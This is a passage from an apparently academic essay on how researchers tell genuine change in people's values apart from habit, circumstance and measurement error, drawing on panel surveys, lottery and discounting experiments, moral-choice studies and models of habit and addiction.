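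Smallenbroek and Stanciu ran such a test across the waves of the Dutch panel, and the scales they tested passed. But the test needs at least three items per scale, so it covered only universalism, benevolence, conformity and achievement. They couldn't test stimulation, which has two items, even though its decline among the young is one of the clearest changes in either Dutch study. Leijen and colleagues checked that the structure of values was the same across generations, but that doesn't show whether one person reads the words the same way twelve years apart.

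Evidence from outside the questionnaire can help where the test can't. If people only reinterpret the word "equality", their opinions on actual incomes would not be expected to change as well. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values* (2025) found that values influenced later attitudes more than attitudes influenced later values, most visibly for marriage and income equality. The effects were necessarily small, because values and attitudes both change so little. An unrecorded change in circumstances could also have changed the value first and the attitude afterwards.

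## Repeated choices and ratings with circumstances recorded

Some studies, unlike most surveys, record people's circumstances along with their answers. Researchers observe the same people many times in known situations, or ask them to make the same choices again a year later and check what has changed in their lives. They can then compare choices made in the same state, as was needed in the delivery example.

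### Profiles that come back

Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (1995) that much apparent inconsistency is a stable pattern of responses to different situations. Their best-known evidence came from a summer camp, where observers spent six weeks recording how children behaved in five kinds of encounter, such as when another child teased them or an adult warned them. One child might lash out at teasing peers and take an adult's warning calmly, while another did the reverse. The two could look equally aggressive if their behavior was averaged over all encounters.

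To check that these profiles were real, the researchers split each child's record in two and compared the halves. They first removed what was typical of all the children in each kind of encounter, because shared patterns, such as being more aggressive when teased than when praised, would make any two profiles look alike. For verbal aggression, the correlation between the two halves of a child's profile averaged just under 0.5, which is quite high given that a handful of encounters measures behavior only roughly. Mischel and Shoda described such a profile as a set of "if … then …" rules.

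This is fairly direct evidence that behavior can vary a lot under a fixed rule, because the same child met the same situation repeatedly. But it covers only six weeks, so it can't show whether the rule lasts for years. It also concerns behavior, which may not reflect the child's values, since a child who hits back when teased may regret it afterwards.

Ewa Skimina, Jan Cieciuch and colleagues applied the same approach to values, using experience sampling, in which people report on what they are doing at several moments during ordinary days. Participants rated how much Schwartz's values mattered to their current activity. Such a rating depends on both what the person cares about and what the situation allows. Someone filling in a tax return may well say that security matters to the task and pleasure doesn't, whatever their priorities. If a person's profile of ratings at work and at home were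 the same a year later, that would point to a stable rule.

### Splitting an answer into three parts

Even when nobody has recorded the situation, researchers can estimate how much situations matter, provided that they ask at least two questions on the same theme each time. Latent state-trait models split an answer like this:

answer to question j on day t = T + S_t + e_jt.

T is the person's lasting level, S_t is whatever pushed all their answers up or down that day, and e_jt is error specific to one question. Answers to two questions share both T and S_t on the same day, but only T on different days. If two questions correlate at 0.60 on the same day and at 0.45 a month apart, lasting differences between people account for 45% of the variance, the day's effect for 15%, and error for the other 40%. The φ test on the General Social Survey couldn't separate the day's effect from error.

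S_t could be a bad night's sleep, a stressful week at work, or a sincere change of heart that lasted three days, and the model can't distinguish between them. But a permanent new job would affect answers on every later day, so it would look like a change in T.

The model also assumes that T stays put, and an analyst who makes it too flexible may never notice that T has moved. Geiser and colleagues (2015) showed this in *Distinguishing State Variability From Trait Change in Longitudinal Data*. As an illustration, take three waves in which answers correlate at 0.50 between waves 1 and 2, 0.50 between waves 2 and 3, and 0.40 between waves 1 and 3. The drop over the longer gap is what drift would produce. But if the analyst lets answers reflect T with a different strength λ at each wave, the model only needs

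λ₁λ₂ = 0.50, λ₂λ₃ = 0.50, λ₁λ₃ = 0.40,

and the values 0.63, 0.79 and 0.63 satisfy all three. The fit is perfect, and the analyst concludes that T never changed and wave 2 happened to measure it especially well.

If the model used a single λ for all waves, it would imply three equal correlations, and the misfit would be visible. Geiser and colleagues therefore require equal loadings before anyone describes the variation as reversible. They also require equal intercepts and a model that includes the average answers, because correlations don't reveal a drift that everyone shares.

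### Risk aversion and patience over many years

Economists have to make a similar split when they ask whether people's attitudes to risk and delay last. Salamanca (2018), in *The Dynamic Properties of Economic Preferences*, used a Dutch household survey in which people say each year how far they agree with statements about safe investments, borrowing to invest, or sacrifices for the future. The analysis covers up to 15 years, with 2,964 people for risk aversion and 1,473 for patience. The model is

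- measured preference = latent preference + error
- latent preference = α × last year's latent preference + effects of age, income and so on + a new shock.

One has to interpret α together with the size of the shocks. When α is 1, nothing changes if there are no shocks, but any shock that occurs lasts forever, so values are not stable if the shocks are large.

Error makes answers a year apart look less alike than the preferences behind them. Salamanca removes its effect with a third answer. Leaving the control variables aside, his estimate is

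α = (covariance of answers two years apart) / (covariance of answers one year apart).

Errors in different years are unrelated, so they affect neither covariance. If answers correlate at 0.70 after one year and 0.68 after two, α is 0.97, and most of the initial drop came from error. The first two rows below include the control variables, and the last row compounds the corrected figure.

| | Risk aversion | Patience |
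|---|---|---|
| One-year persistence, uncorrected | 0.670 | 0.636 |
| One-year persistence (α), corrected | 0.966 | 0.985 |
| Share of variance due to error | 30% | 36% |
| Variance of each year's new shocks | 0.048 | below 0.001 |
| Implied persistence over ten years | 0.71 | 0.86 |

Patience and risk aversion both change slowly in Salamanca's results. The paper concludes that patience is stable and risk aversion is not, because only the α for risk aversion differs significantly from 1, the value for complete stability. But ordinary significance tests can mislead when α is close to 1, and two further tests in the paper rejected complete stability for patience as well. Slow changes also accumulate; by the model's figures, about half the variance in underlying risk aversion after ten years comes from shocks during those years.

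Fixed baselines can also produce an α this high. Suppose that everyone has a fixed baseline, which makes up 60% of the variance. Another 10% comes from passing circumstances, such as a spell of debt, whose influence halves every year, and error makes up the rest. The covariance is then 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65 after one year and 0.60 + 0.025 = 0.625 after two, which gives an α of 0.96. The two explanations can be told apart only over longer gaps. After ten years, answers would correlate at 0.60 with fixed baselines, but at about 0.46 if preferences kept drifting. Salamanca's corrected estimates over longer gaps show both preferences "relatively unchanging for over a decade", which, if anything, favors fixed baselines.

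One of Salamanca's side checks also gives a rough idea of the size of the daily part, S_t. He corrected for error in half of the questions using the other half from the same day, instead of an earlier year's answers. Estimated persistence was much lower, at 0.81 for risk aversion and 0.73 for patience. He suspects that mood or weather had pushed all of a day's answers the same way, which this correction can't remove. Dividing these figures by the higher ones from the earlier-year correction gives 0.83 for risk aversion and 0.74 for patience. If he is right, roughly a sixth of what the risk questions had in common on a given day was temporary, as was about a quarter of what the patience questions had in common.

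Choice tasks give much less consistent results than questionnaires. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. They estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error, at 0.61 for self-rated willingness to take risks, 0.60 for reports of how often people do risky things, and 0.25 for choice tasks such as lotteries. The 0.60 is an average over very different habits, from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for unethical behavior. At a reliability of 0.25, two scores from a person who hasn't changed will typically differ by √(2 × 0.75), or about 1.2 standard deviations.

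People's self-ratings also correlate only weakly with their choices in tasks, at about 0.1 or less. Correcting for the unreliability of both measures raises the correlation to at most about 0.26, so the two mostly measure different things. A claim that someone's "risk preference" has drifted is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researcher measured it.

### When the circumstances are on file

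Andersen, Lau and colleagues (2008), in *Lost in state space*, were among the first to retest risk preferences while recording people's circumstances. Over 17 months, they had Danish adults repeat a series of lottery choices and asked about their finances. Individuals' risk attitudes changed, but with no general trend towards more or less caution. Some of the changes followed people's finances. Economic Logic's *Are preferences stable?* (2008), a blog summary of the study, reports that a more optimistic outlook was associated with a coefficient of relative risk aversion about 0.20 lower. This difference is modest. In place of a 50–50 gamble between 1,000 and 2,000 kroner, someone with a coefficient of 0.7 would accept a certain 1,440 kroner, while someone with a coefficient of 0.5 would want at least 1,457.

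State-dependent values could easily produce this result. A person with more money to fall back on can be less bothered by a loss than they once would have been, without having changed how they rank outcomes. But participants reported their own finances, and someone who had become bolder for other reasons might also describe their prospects more optimistically.

Tax records don't have that weakness. For *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, Meier and Sprenger (2015) studied clients of a Boston center that helps people on low incomes file their taxes. In 2007 and again in 2008, clients made 22 choices between $50 later and a smaller sum sooner, and one in ten was paid according to one of those choices. Among the 203 people with consistent answers in both years, choices a year apart correlated at about 0.5, and 43% switched from the smaller to the larger sum at the same point both times.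 Changes in income, employment, family or expected refund, as shown in the tax returns, did not predict whose patience had changed.

Meier and Sprenger suggest that the remaining instability may be error, which is plausible. Their result is weaker evidence against state-dependence, because a tax return leaves out most of what might affect a person's choices on a given day, such as an overdue bill or a sick child. With 203 people, a correlation also has to exceed about 0.14 to be statistically significant, and noise in the choices would make any real correlation with income look smaller.

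Comparing participants doesn't help separate value drift from the effect of a circumstance that changes for everyone at once. In *Constant Discounting, Temporal Instability, and Dynamic Inconsistency in Denmark*, Harrison, Lau and Yoo (2024) found that Danish adults' average annual discount rate, the yearly return they require for waiting, fell from 10.9% in 2009 to 7.5% in 2010, and they reject the hypothesis that patience was stable. But a person who can earn 5% at the bank has good reason to refuse to wait for less, however patient they are. Meier and Sprenger mention an earlier study in which people's stated discount rates rose along with inflation in the 1970s. A change in interest rates between the two Danish waves, which everyone in the study would have faced, could likewise explain part of the fall.

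The same Danish project also shows how much an estimate of stability depends on who takes part and how the analyst assumes people choose. Of 1,996 people invited, 413 came to the first session and 182 to the second. Harrison, Lau and Yoo (2019) calculate in *Risk Attitudes, Sample Selection and Attrition in a Longitudinal Field Experiment* that ignoring this self-selection would have roughly doubled their estimate of the average Dane's initial risk aversion under expected utility theory, in which people weigh outcomes by their actual probabilities. The correlation between a person's risk aversion in the two sessions was 0.36 under that theory and 0.69 under one that lets people over- or underweight probabilities. Both analyses used the same choices and differed only in the assumed planner, in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

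### A lottery for a tailoring course

Dasgupta and colleagues studied 121 women in Delhi, 82 of whom won places on a subsidized six-month tailoring course in a public lottery. The course raised monthly income by 150% relative to the women who missed out. All 121 played two games before the lottery and again five months after the course. In one, each woman had 50 rupees and could stake any part of it on an even chance of getting back four times the stake. In the other, she filled bags with beans for a minute. She chose beforehand whether to earn 4 rupees a bag, or 16 rupees a bag but only if she filled at least as many as an opponent.

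On average, neither risk aversion nor willingness to compete changed significantly in either group, and Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that both results are consistent with stable, state-dependent preferences. Only the 39 women who were not trained could have provided evidence against this, because the trained women's state had changed, and the theory allows preferences to change or stay the same when that happens.

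Dasgupta and colleagues compare the variation in choices between women with the variation within the same woman over time, and treat it as a sign of stability if the first is larger. For risk aversion among those 39 women, the sums are 22.3 between women and 17.6 within. But with two readings per woman, the sums would be nearly equal even if everyone chose at random. They imply a correlation of only about 0.13 between a woman's first choice and her second. Taken literally, this weak correlation is evidence against stable preferences, since these women's state had not changed.

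It is much more likely that a single 50-rupee decision is a poor measure of a person's attitude to risk, which would fit the low reliability of choice tasks in the meta-analysis. The 39 women's lives also changed over the year, even though they had lost the lottery.

The comparison between the two groups is better evidence, because the lottery decided who was in each group. Its estimate of the course's effect on risk aversion is 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.28 to 0.38. The women's scores had a standard deviation of 0.44 at the start, so the course could have had a large effect or none.

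The women's predictions did become more accurate in both groups. Before the first round, they expected to fill, on average, 2.9 times as many bags as they managed, and a year later 2.2 times as many. The first round had presumably changed their beliefs about their own speed, so repeating a test can itself change the state of the people who take it.

### Who should get the kidney?

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, looked for change in moral judgments over days instead of years. Their participants saw pairs of hypothetical patients and chose which one should receive the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient:

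- number of child dependents
- years of life a transplant would add
- alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis
- past violent crimes
- obesity
- hours of work per week after a transplant
- years on the waiting list
- chance that the body would reject the kidney.

Each session had 60 pairs, with up to three days between sessions. The results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions. Only 132 completed all five.

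Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. Keswani and colleagues shuffled the order of the facts and the left-right position of the patients so that participants wouldn't recognize the repeats. Participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favored the same patient.

People changed their answers more often on pairs that their other choices suggested they would find difficult. People who weighed many facts or took longer to respond also changed their answers somewhat more often. Keswani and colleagues infer that the changes aren't just random noise. But noise would also make answers change more often on difficult pairs. Under Boltzmann rationality with fixed values, the chance of giving the less usual answer is 1/(1 + exp(β|Δ|)), where |Δ| is how strongly the person prefers one patient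 to the other. This chance is higher for close choices, rising from 6% when β|Δ| is 2.75 to 20% when it is 1.39. The repeated pairs on their own therefore don't show that anyone's values changed.

A second measure tests more directly for a change in values. For each person and session, Keswani and colleagues fitted a model that gives a weight to each of the eight facts. They then used each person's models to predict choices for 10,000 random pairs and measured how often the predictions agreed beyond chance. Agreement was slightly lower between sessions that were further apart (rank correlation −0.12). Constant noise wouldn't cause this decline, because it would make models from neighboring sessions disagree as much as models from distant ones. So some people probably changed how they decided, though the correlation is weak.

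Splitting the sample at the median of each measure gives four groups:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Similar | 147 | Started with few facts and came to rely on even fewer |
| Steady | Different | 49 | Started with more facts and came to rely on fewer |
| Unsteady | Similar | 55 | Used many facts throughout, with little change |
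| Unsteady | Different | 153 | Used many facts throughout, with shifting weights |

The shifting weights in the last group are weaker evidence than they look. Keswani and colleagues measure the shift as a running total of squared changes, which cannot decrease. Estimating eight weights from 60 choices is imprecise, especially for someone who answers inconsistently, and the error adds to the total at every session even if the person's real priorities stay the same.

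Models trained on each person's own choices were wrong 16 percentage points more often in the last group than in the first. GPT-2, a language model trained on everyone's choices together, had a gap of only 5 points but made more errors than the individual models in every group. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because even a perfect model of someone who departs from their usual answer one time in five will be wrong one time in five. But in the last group, errors became more frequent as more questions had passed since training, which constant noise can't explain. This trend was significant for three of the four sessions that Keswani and colleagues used for training.

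But the choices don't show why people changed. Those in the first two groups came to rely on fewer facts, perhaps because they were tired and wanted to finish, or perhaps because comparing dozens of patients had helped them work out what they thought mattered most. Either would leave the same record, but only the second is a reason for an AI system to follow the later choices. In the unsteady groups, some people may not have formed a view yet, while others may prefer to consider each case afresh. Keswani and colleagues conclude that even repeated choices lack the information needed to identify the mechanism behind an individual's choices, and that researchers should also collect people's reasons.

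Some of the missing information might be available without asking participants. Fatigue builds up during a session and has mostly gone a day or two later, while a considered view carries over. If someone relies on three facts by the end of one session and is back to six at the start of the next, they were probably tired. If they still rely on three at the start of the next session, fatigue is a poor explanation, though boredom with the whole study could still explain it. It is therefore useful to record how far into the session each choice came, and every participant goes from the start of a session to the end several times.

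### Many returns or many years

The children at the summer camp faced each kind of encounter many times, but the analyses in the Boston, Delhi and 17-month Danish studies compared only two dates. If someone's finances improved between those dates, there was a record of their choices before and after the improvement, but not of what they would choose if their finances got worse again. Such studies can show that a state shifts choices on average, by comparing people whose circumstances changed with people whose circumstances didn't, but they can't show that any one person is following a fixed rule.

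Salamanca's panel is long enough for drift, but it does not record the day on which people answered, and its yearly records of income and family show their circumstances only roughly. Keswani and colleagues have hundreds of choices per person, but over two weeks at most and with almost no information about the person's state. None of these studies has data on people returning to the same state many times over enough years for their values to change.

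Psychologists use a design called a measurement burst, in which participants answer several times a day for a week or two, then repeat the process a year or more later. Two weeks with five prompts a day give 70 answers. If the person is calm for half of them, each burst gives 35 calm answers, close to the 39 needed in the delivery example to detect a rise from 20% to 50%. However, answers only hours apart tend to resemble each other, which raises the number needed. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% would take about four months of five prompts a day in each burst.

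## Habit models and records of purchases

Shops, card companies and delivery apps have records of hundreds of dated choices by the same household over several years, often with the prices it faced, which the repeated-choice studies lacked. These records are hard to interpret because one purchase can affect the next. A household that got used to delivered food in a busy spring may still be ordering it in a calm autumn. This could be a habit that is still wearing off or a change in values, or perhaps the household always liked delivery.

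### How long a habit lasts

A simple habit model keeps a running average of past consumption, called the habit stock, s. If c is the number of delivered dinners a week, then

- this month's orders: c = a + b·s
- next month's stock: s′ = (1 − δ)s + δc.

Here a is how much the person would order without any habit, b is the strength of the habit, and δ is how quickly new orders replace old ones in the average. If b is below 1, orders settle at a baseline of a/(1 − b). After a temporary push, the distance from the baseline is multiplied each month by 1 − δ(1 − b), so it shrinks over time.

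Suppose δ = 0.5 and two people each normally order two dinners a week. One has a weak habit (a = 1, b = 0.5) and the other a strong one (a = 0.1, b = 0.95). During a month of deadlines, each orders six dinners a week, which raises their habit stocks from 2 to 4 by the time the deadlines end.

| Time since the deadlines ended | Weak habit: orders a week | Strong habit: orders a week |
|---|---|---|
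| First month | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 3 months later | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| 12 months later | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 36 months later | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The weak habit loses a quarter of its excess each month, so half is gone after about 2.4 months. The strong habit loses 2.5% a month, so half is gone after about 27 months. A year's record of the person with the strong habit would look like value drift, because orders almost double and stay high. They fall from about 17 a month to 15 over that year, but this decline is hard to detect because chance alone typically moves a monthly count by nearly three.

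The second person's rule has not changed, since a and b are the same as before. The habit stock is a state that usually moves slowly, but it can move quickly if something interrupts the orders. One month without the app would return the stock from 4 to its old baseline of 2, ending a habit that would otherwise take years to fade. Someone who had really come to prefer delivery would go back to ordering about four times a week as soon as the app returned.

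### Fixed preferences that settle at a new level

The people in this model never look ahead, but the consumer in Becker and Murphy's *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988) does. This consumer gets utility u(y, c, S) from ordinary goods y, an addictive good c and a stock S of past consumption, which Stigler and Becker had called "consumption capital" in an earlier paper. The consumer knows that consuming more today will change tomorrow's stock, and weighs any later harm or benefit along with the purchase price.

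In this theory a person is potentially addicted if consuming more now leads them to consume more later. That happens when

(σ + 2δ) × α_cS > −α_SS.

The term α_cS measures how much a larger stock raises the value of one more unit, and −α_SS measures how fast additions to the stock become more harmful. The symbol σ is the person's discount rate, and δ is the rate at which the effects of past consumption wear off. A higher discount rate makes the condition easier to meet, so the theory predicts that impatient people are more prone to harmful addictions.

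If this effect is strong enough, the person can have two resting levels with a tipping point between them. To see how this works, replace the straight line of the simple model with an invented curve,

c = s + 0.05(s − 1)(s − 3)(6 − s).

Orders can now stay constant at one, three or six dinners a week, but three is a tipping point. With a stock of 2, the person orders 1.8 times a week and the stock falls, while with a stock of 4, they order 4.3 times a week and it rises.

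Suppose this person normally orders once a week and then has one very busy month. If they order four times a week that month, the stock reaches 2.5, and they gradually return to one order a week. If they order every night, the stock reaches 4, and they then keep climbing towards six dinners a week, even though they are no busier than before that month.

Becker and Murphy use this mechanism to explain how a temporary event can leave someone with stable preferences permanently addicted. Their examples include peer pressure in adolescence and the stress of fighting in Vietnam. Most veterans who were addicted to drugs there stopped after coming home, but many did not, and others became dependent on alcohol instead.

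Whether the person who now orders six dinners a week has drifted depends on whether the state includes the habit stock. An interruption could again distinguish a habit from a change that doesn't depend on the stock. If the change came from habit, two months without delivery would cut the stock from 6 to 1.5, below the tipping point, and the person would gradually return to one dinner a week. This resembles the theory's claim that strong addictions end only when people quit "cold turkey".

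In Becker and Murphy's model, the consumer follows a single consistent plan, so someone who expects cigarettes to cost more next year should already smoke less this year, while a person who acts only on past habit would not. Becker and Murphy anticipate the complaint that they have only renamed a change in preferences. They reply that many rival theories describe two personalities fighting for control, one of which joins Alcoholics Anonymous to restrain the other.

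Becker, Grossman and Murphy looked for this pattern in annual cigarette sales per head. They estimated that a 10% price rise lasting one period reduces consumption by about 0.7% in the period before and 1.5% in the period after. Any habit model predicts the later drop, because people who smoked less while the price was high carry a smaller stock of habit into the next period. The earlier drop is the evidence that smokers plan ahead. Sales per head can't show how many smokers do this, and neither figure shows whether smokers' underlying tastes were changing for other reasons.

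### Habits and lasting differences

Becker and Murphy point out that people tend to smoke either a lot or not at all, which a tipping point between the two would explain. But we would see much the same pattern if some people had always liked smoking and others never had. This is Heckman's problem of telling habit effects apart from lasting differences between people.

Suppose half of all shoppers buy brand A 90% of the time, the other half buy it 10% of the time, and no purchase affects the next. If their records are pooled, shoppers will still appear to have a habit. Those who have just bought A buy it again (0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1²)/0.5 = 82% of the time, while those who have just bought B switch to A only 18% of the time.

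Identical shoppers who do have a habit could produce the same figures. If everyone repeats their last purchase 82% of the time, any two consecutive purchases look the same in both populations. A third purchase separates them:

| Purchases in order | Two kinds of shopper, no habit | One kind of shopper, strong habit |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 41% | 41% |
| A, B | 9% | 9% |
| A, A, B | 4.5% | 7.4% |
| B, A, A | 4.5% | 7.4% |
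| A, B, A | 4.5% | 1.6% |

If a shopper has no habit, every order of the same purchases is equally likely, which is the idea behind the φ test for survey panels. A habit makes purchases of the same brand cluster together, so the brand sequence A, B, A becomes rare.

Heckman tabulated real histories of this kind for married women in the United States. Adding up his two three-year periods, 1968–70 and 1971–73, gives these counts:

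| Years in which the woman worked | Aged 45–59 in 1968 | Aged 30–44 in 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 13 | 32 |
| Second and third | 12 | 39 |
| First and third | 3 | 13 |
| First only | 12 | 28 |
| Third only | 10 | 29 |
| Second only | 9 | 9 |

If each woman had a fixed chance of working, the first three rows would be about equal, and so would the last three. Neither set is close to equal among the younger women. Yet Heckman found that past work had a substantial effect on present work for the older women and only a weak effect for the younger ones.

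Hidden influences that last for a while, such as a sick parent who needs care, also cause clustering. Heckman allowed for such influences and estimated that, for the older women, they correlated at about 0.92 from one year to the next and 0.85 over two years. This drop is consistent with influences that fade gradually, since 0.92 × 0.92 is about 0.85, whereas a fixed trait would have kept the two correlations equal.

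Value drift can cause clustering too. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) gives a version of the order test for people whose states are recorded. Swapping two periods with the same state should not change the probability of a person's choices. If it does, the person was not choosing with a fixed probability in each state. According to the paper, this failure doesn't show whether the cause was a habit effect, a hidden influence that persisted, or a change in the type of person.

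If the analyst is willing to assume that the only memory is of the last purchase, order can also measure the size of the habit. Let the log-odds of buying A be α, plus γ if the last purchase was also A, where α can differ from person to person. Now compare shoppers who bought A, A, B, B with those who bought A, B, A, B. Given the same first purchase,

P(A, A, B, B) / P(A, B, A, B) = e^γ.

Because the personal term α cancels, this holds in any mixture of shoppers. If the first sequence is twice as common as the second, having just bought A doubles the odds of buying it again. But a shopper who started to like A less halfway through would also produce A, A, B, B, which would raise the formula's estimate of habit.

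Econometricians have extended comparisons like this to more realistic cases. *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Processes and Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2025) investigates how many periods an analyst needs when people's earlier choices may affect their later circumstances, as when an app sends coupons to anyone who has just ordered. *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models* (2026) covers choices among several options, where buying one brand may affect the appeal of each of the others differently.

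The estimated habit also depends on how the analyst models lasting differences between households. *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2021) notes that earlier studies of supermarket scanner records relied on random-effects models, which usually assume a particular distribution of tastes across households. If the analyst assumes a bell curve but households actually fall into two groups, some of the clustering that the curve can't explain may end up in the habit estimate. The paper instead leaves the distribution open and estimates how much more likely the average household is to buy a brand because it bought that brand last time. In the example with two kinds of shopper, that effect is zero, even though the raw gap is 82% − 18% = 64 points.

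### What else was on the shelf

The options people passed up are informative too. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, study people whose tastes may change over time in any way, except that past choices don't affect current tastes. Yesterday's purchase can still predict today's, because tastes usually last and the purchase reveals something about them. But it predicts today's purchase only through what it reveals, so two histories that reveal the same thing about someone's tastes must lead to the same later choices.

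Suppose 60% of shoppers in one town buy brand x and 40% buy y. In a similar town that also sells brand z, 60% buy x, 25% buy y and 15% buy z. Brand z has taken customers only from y, so the same kind of people bought x in both towns, and they must go on to buy x at the same rate. No pattern of independently changing tastes could explain a difference caused merely by seeing z on the shelf.

Frick and colleagues prove that data could have come from some process of changing tastes if and only if they meet this condition, a similar one for choices involving lotteries, and some standard technical requirements. So even a theory that allows unlimited drift rules out some patterns of choice, provided that the analyst can see similar people choosing from different sets of options.

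The same paper compares changing tastes with learning about a fixed taste. Someone who picks y over x while still unsure which they like better may switch after learning more. But they can't be certain in advance that they will switch, because then they would already have picked x. So at least some of the people who chose y should choose it again. If they all switched to x, learning about a fixed taste would be a poor explanation, unless they had all received the same news.

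*Consumption Dependent Random Utility* (Turansick 2025) models habits by letting tastes depend on past choices as well as on outside circumstances. Two of its examples show that ordinary records can fail to distinguish these influences. In one, people choose between two goods at random and then always prefer whichever they chose. In the other, half the people live where it always rains and wear raincoats, and the other half live where it never rains and wear T-shirts. In both examples, the population splits evenly at the first choice and nobody switches afterward, so the records are identical.

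Changing what is available the first time can separate the two explanations. If only habit links the two choices, the item a person chose first affects the second choice, but the items they turned down do not. Turansick proves that exactly this condition distinguishes pure habit from the more general model. In the brand example, suppose B sells out one week and everyone buys A. When B returns, shoppers with the strong habit buy A 82% of the time, as they would if they had chosen A freely. In the population with two kinds of shopper and no habit, the share buying A returns immediately to 50%, because a purchase made when only A was available gives no information about who likes A.

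A stock-out that forces people to buy A for a week can also distinguish habit from value drift, which the order of purchases couldn't do. If tastes change for reasons unrelated to past purchases, that week won't affect what people buy later, as it would under habit. The stock-out has to be unrelated to demand, so one caused by A's rival becoming fashionable would not qualify. A stock-out also doesn't help separate drift from a hidden state such as the weather, since neither depends on what people bought.

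Turansick also finds that menus can't show whether people think ahead if their first choices don't depend on what will be available later. That is why Becker and his co-authors needed evidence that smokers respond to *future* prices.

### Tests that use prices

Stock-outs are rare, but prices change often. Price changes also meet two of the requirements for a test of drift, because the purchase record doesn't depend on the customer's own account and earlier prices often return. Last year's price affects this year's purchases mainly through habit, because a customer with no habit and no supply left at home has no reason to care what a pack cost last year.

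Revealed-preference tests check whether any fixed ranking of goods could explain a series of purchases at the prices of the time, without assuming a formula for utility. Suppose that one month a delivered dinner costs $10 and a meal kit $20, and a household buys two dinners and four kits for $100. The next month the prices are swapped, and it buys four dinners and two kits, again for $100. Each month it could have bought the other month's combination for $80. If the household prefers more to less, no fixed ranking fits these purchases, because it has chosen each combination over the other when it could afford both.

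But habit could explain such a reversal, since the dinners in the first month may have made dinners more attractive in the second. Crawford (2010), in *Habits Revealed*, extends the test to allow for this. The idea is to split the market price of a habit-forming good into two hidden parts:

market price = value of consuming it now + value of its effect next period.

A smoker who pays $8 for a pack might put the pleasure at $11 and the later harm at −$3. A computer searches for a discount rate and a set of hidden values like these that fit every purchase. Some version of the habit model can explain the household's record perfectly if, and only if, such a combination exists.

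A fixed utility function could explain the purchases of considerably more households in a consumer panel once it allowed for habits. Where the model still failed, allowing for modest differences in the prices and interest rates that households faced was enough to make it fit. Crawford notes that passing the test doesn't prove the model is right, and reports that some households fit at least three different models. Coarse data can also help a model pass, because adding up purchases over a longer period smooths them out and makes them look habitual.

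A more basic ambiguity is between habit and anticipation, in which people enjoy something more or less because of what they expect to consume later. *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability* (Crawford and Polisson, 2013) shows that, without assumptions about the form of people's preferences, no finite record of prices, interest rates and purchases can distinguish the two models. For example, a person who looks forward to Friday's takeaway can have the same purchase record as one who is still influenced by last Friday's.

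Models with a longer memory have more freedom, so they fit purchase data almost automatically. *I'll never forget my first cigarette* (2013) therefore judges models by predictive success, a measure that is higher when a model fits real purchases and lower when it would also fit random ones. In Spanish household data, a model with a habit stock that wears off gradually explained cigarette purchases better than a model with a short memory or one with no habit.

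### The smallest change in taste

If no fixed tastes fit, the next step is to measure how much they must have changed. Adams and colleagues, whose study of British tobacco purchases found larger taste shifts among more educated people, write utility in period t as

u = v(q) + α_t × tobacco,

where v(q) is a fixed utility from everything bought, including tobacco, and α_t is an extra liking for tobacco, or dislike if it is negative. They prove that, as long as the amount of tobacco changes every period, *some* series of α_t can explain any prices and purchases whatever. The fact that a change in taste fits is therefore no evidence that one occurred. To get something more informative, Adams and colleagues look for the series with the smallest sum of squares.

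A change in tastes can be expressed as a "virtual price", the price at which someone with the original tastes would have bought the same amount. If a pack of cigarettes costs £5 and a smoker's willingness to pay for it has dropped by £2, they behave as though their tastes were unchanged and the price were £7. An anti-smoking campaign that causes this drop has the same effect on their purchases as a £2 tax.

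The study covers people aged 25 to 35 in 1980 and follows their age group until 2000, a period in which tobacco became much more expensive relative to other goods. It counts people who left school by 15 as less educated. Within each education group it takes three points in the distribution of spending on tobacco, as a share of the budget:

| Smoking level | Less educated | More educated | Clear difference in taste by education? |
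|---|---|---|---|
| Light (55th percentile) | Bought tobacco throughout | Bought none from 1983 | Yes |
| Moderate (65th percentile) | Bought tobacco throughout | Bought none by 2000 | Yes |
| Heavy (75th percentile) | Bought tobacco throughout | Still bought tobacco in 2000 | No |

When the researchers also split people by how much they drank, the gap between education levels was statistically clear only among moderate smokers who drank little. Among heavy smokers who drank heavily, willingness to pay for tobacco hardly changed, whatever their education.

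With only two categories of goods, tobacco and everything else, a group's choices are always consistent with fixed tastes if it buys less tobacco as the price rises, however steep the fall. Much of the test's force comes from requiring all six groups to share one function v(q). Under that requirement, people who bought different amounts at the same prices and with the same budget must have different α_t. The published figures, which take less educated heavy smokers in 1980 as the starting point, therefore combine lasting differences between groups with changes over time. They don't directly measure the part of the fall in smoking that prices can't explain, and only the year-to-year change in a group's figure is relevant to drift.

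The survey drew a new sample of about 7,000 households each year, so it did not follow the same people over time. The researchers assumed that taste changes never altered people's rank within their education group. On that assumption, the 65th percentile in 1990 represents the same sort of person as the 65th percentile in 1980. But if some moderate smokers quit and some light smokers became moderate smokers in their place, the method would miss both changes.

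Habit could also explain part of the measured taste change. The researchers used data from every second year because they had evidence that smoking habits weaken within two years. But that weakening may not be enough to rule out habit as an explanation. In the strong-habit example, more than half of the effect of a temporary push would remain after two years.

A permanent price rise causes a similar problem, because its effect keeps growing. Suppose a higher delivery fee lowers a from 0.1 to 0.05 for the person with the strong habit. Their baseline falls from two dinners a week to one, but they still order 1.95 a week in the first month and about 1.5 a week after two years. An analyst who compared each year's orders with that year's fee would see orders falling while the fee stayed the same, and might well conclude that the person was losing their taste for delivery.

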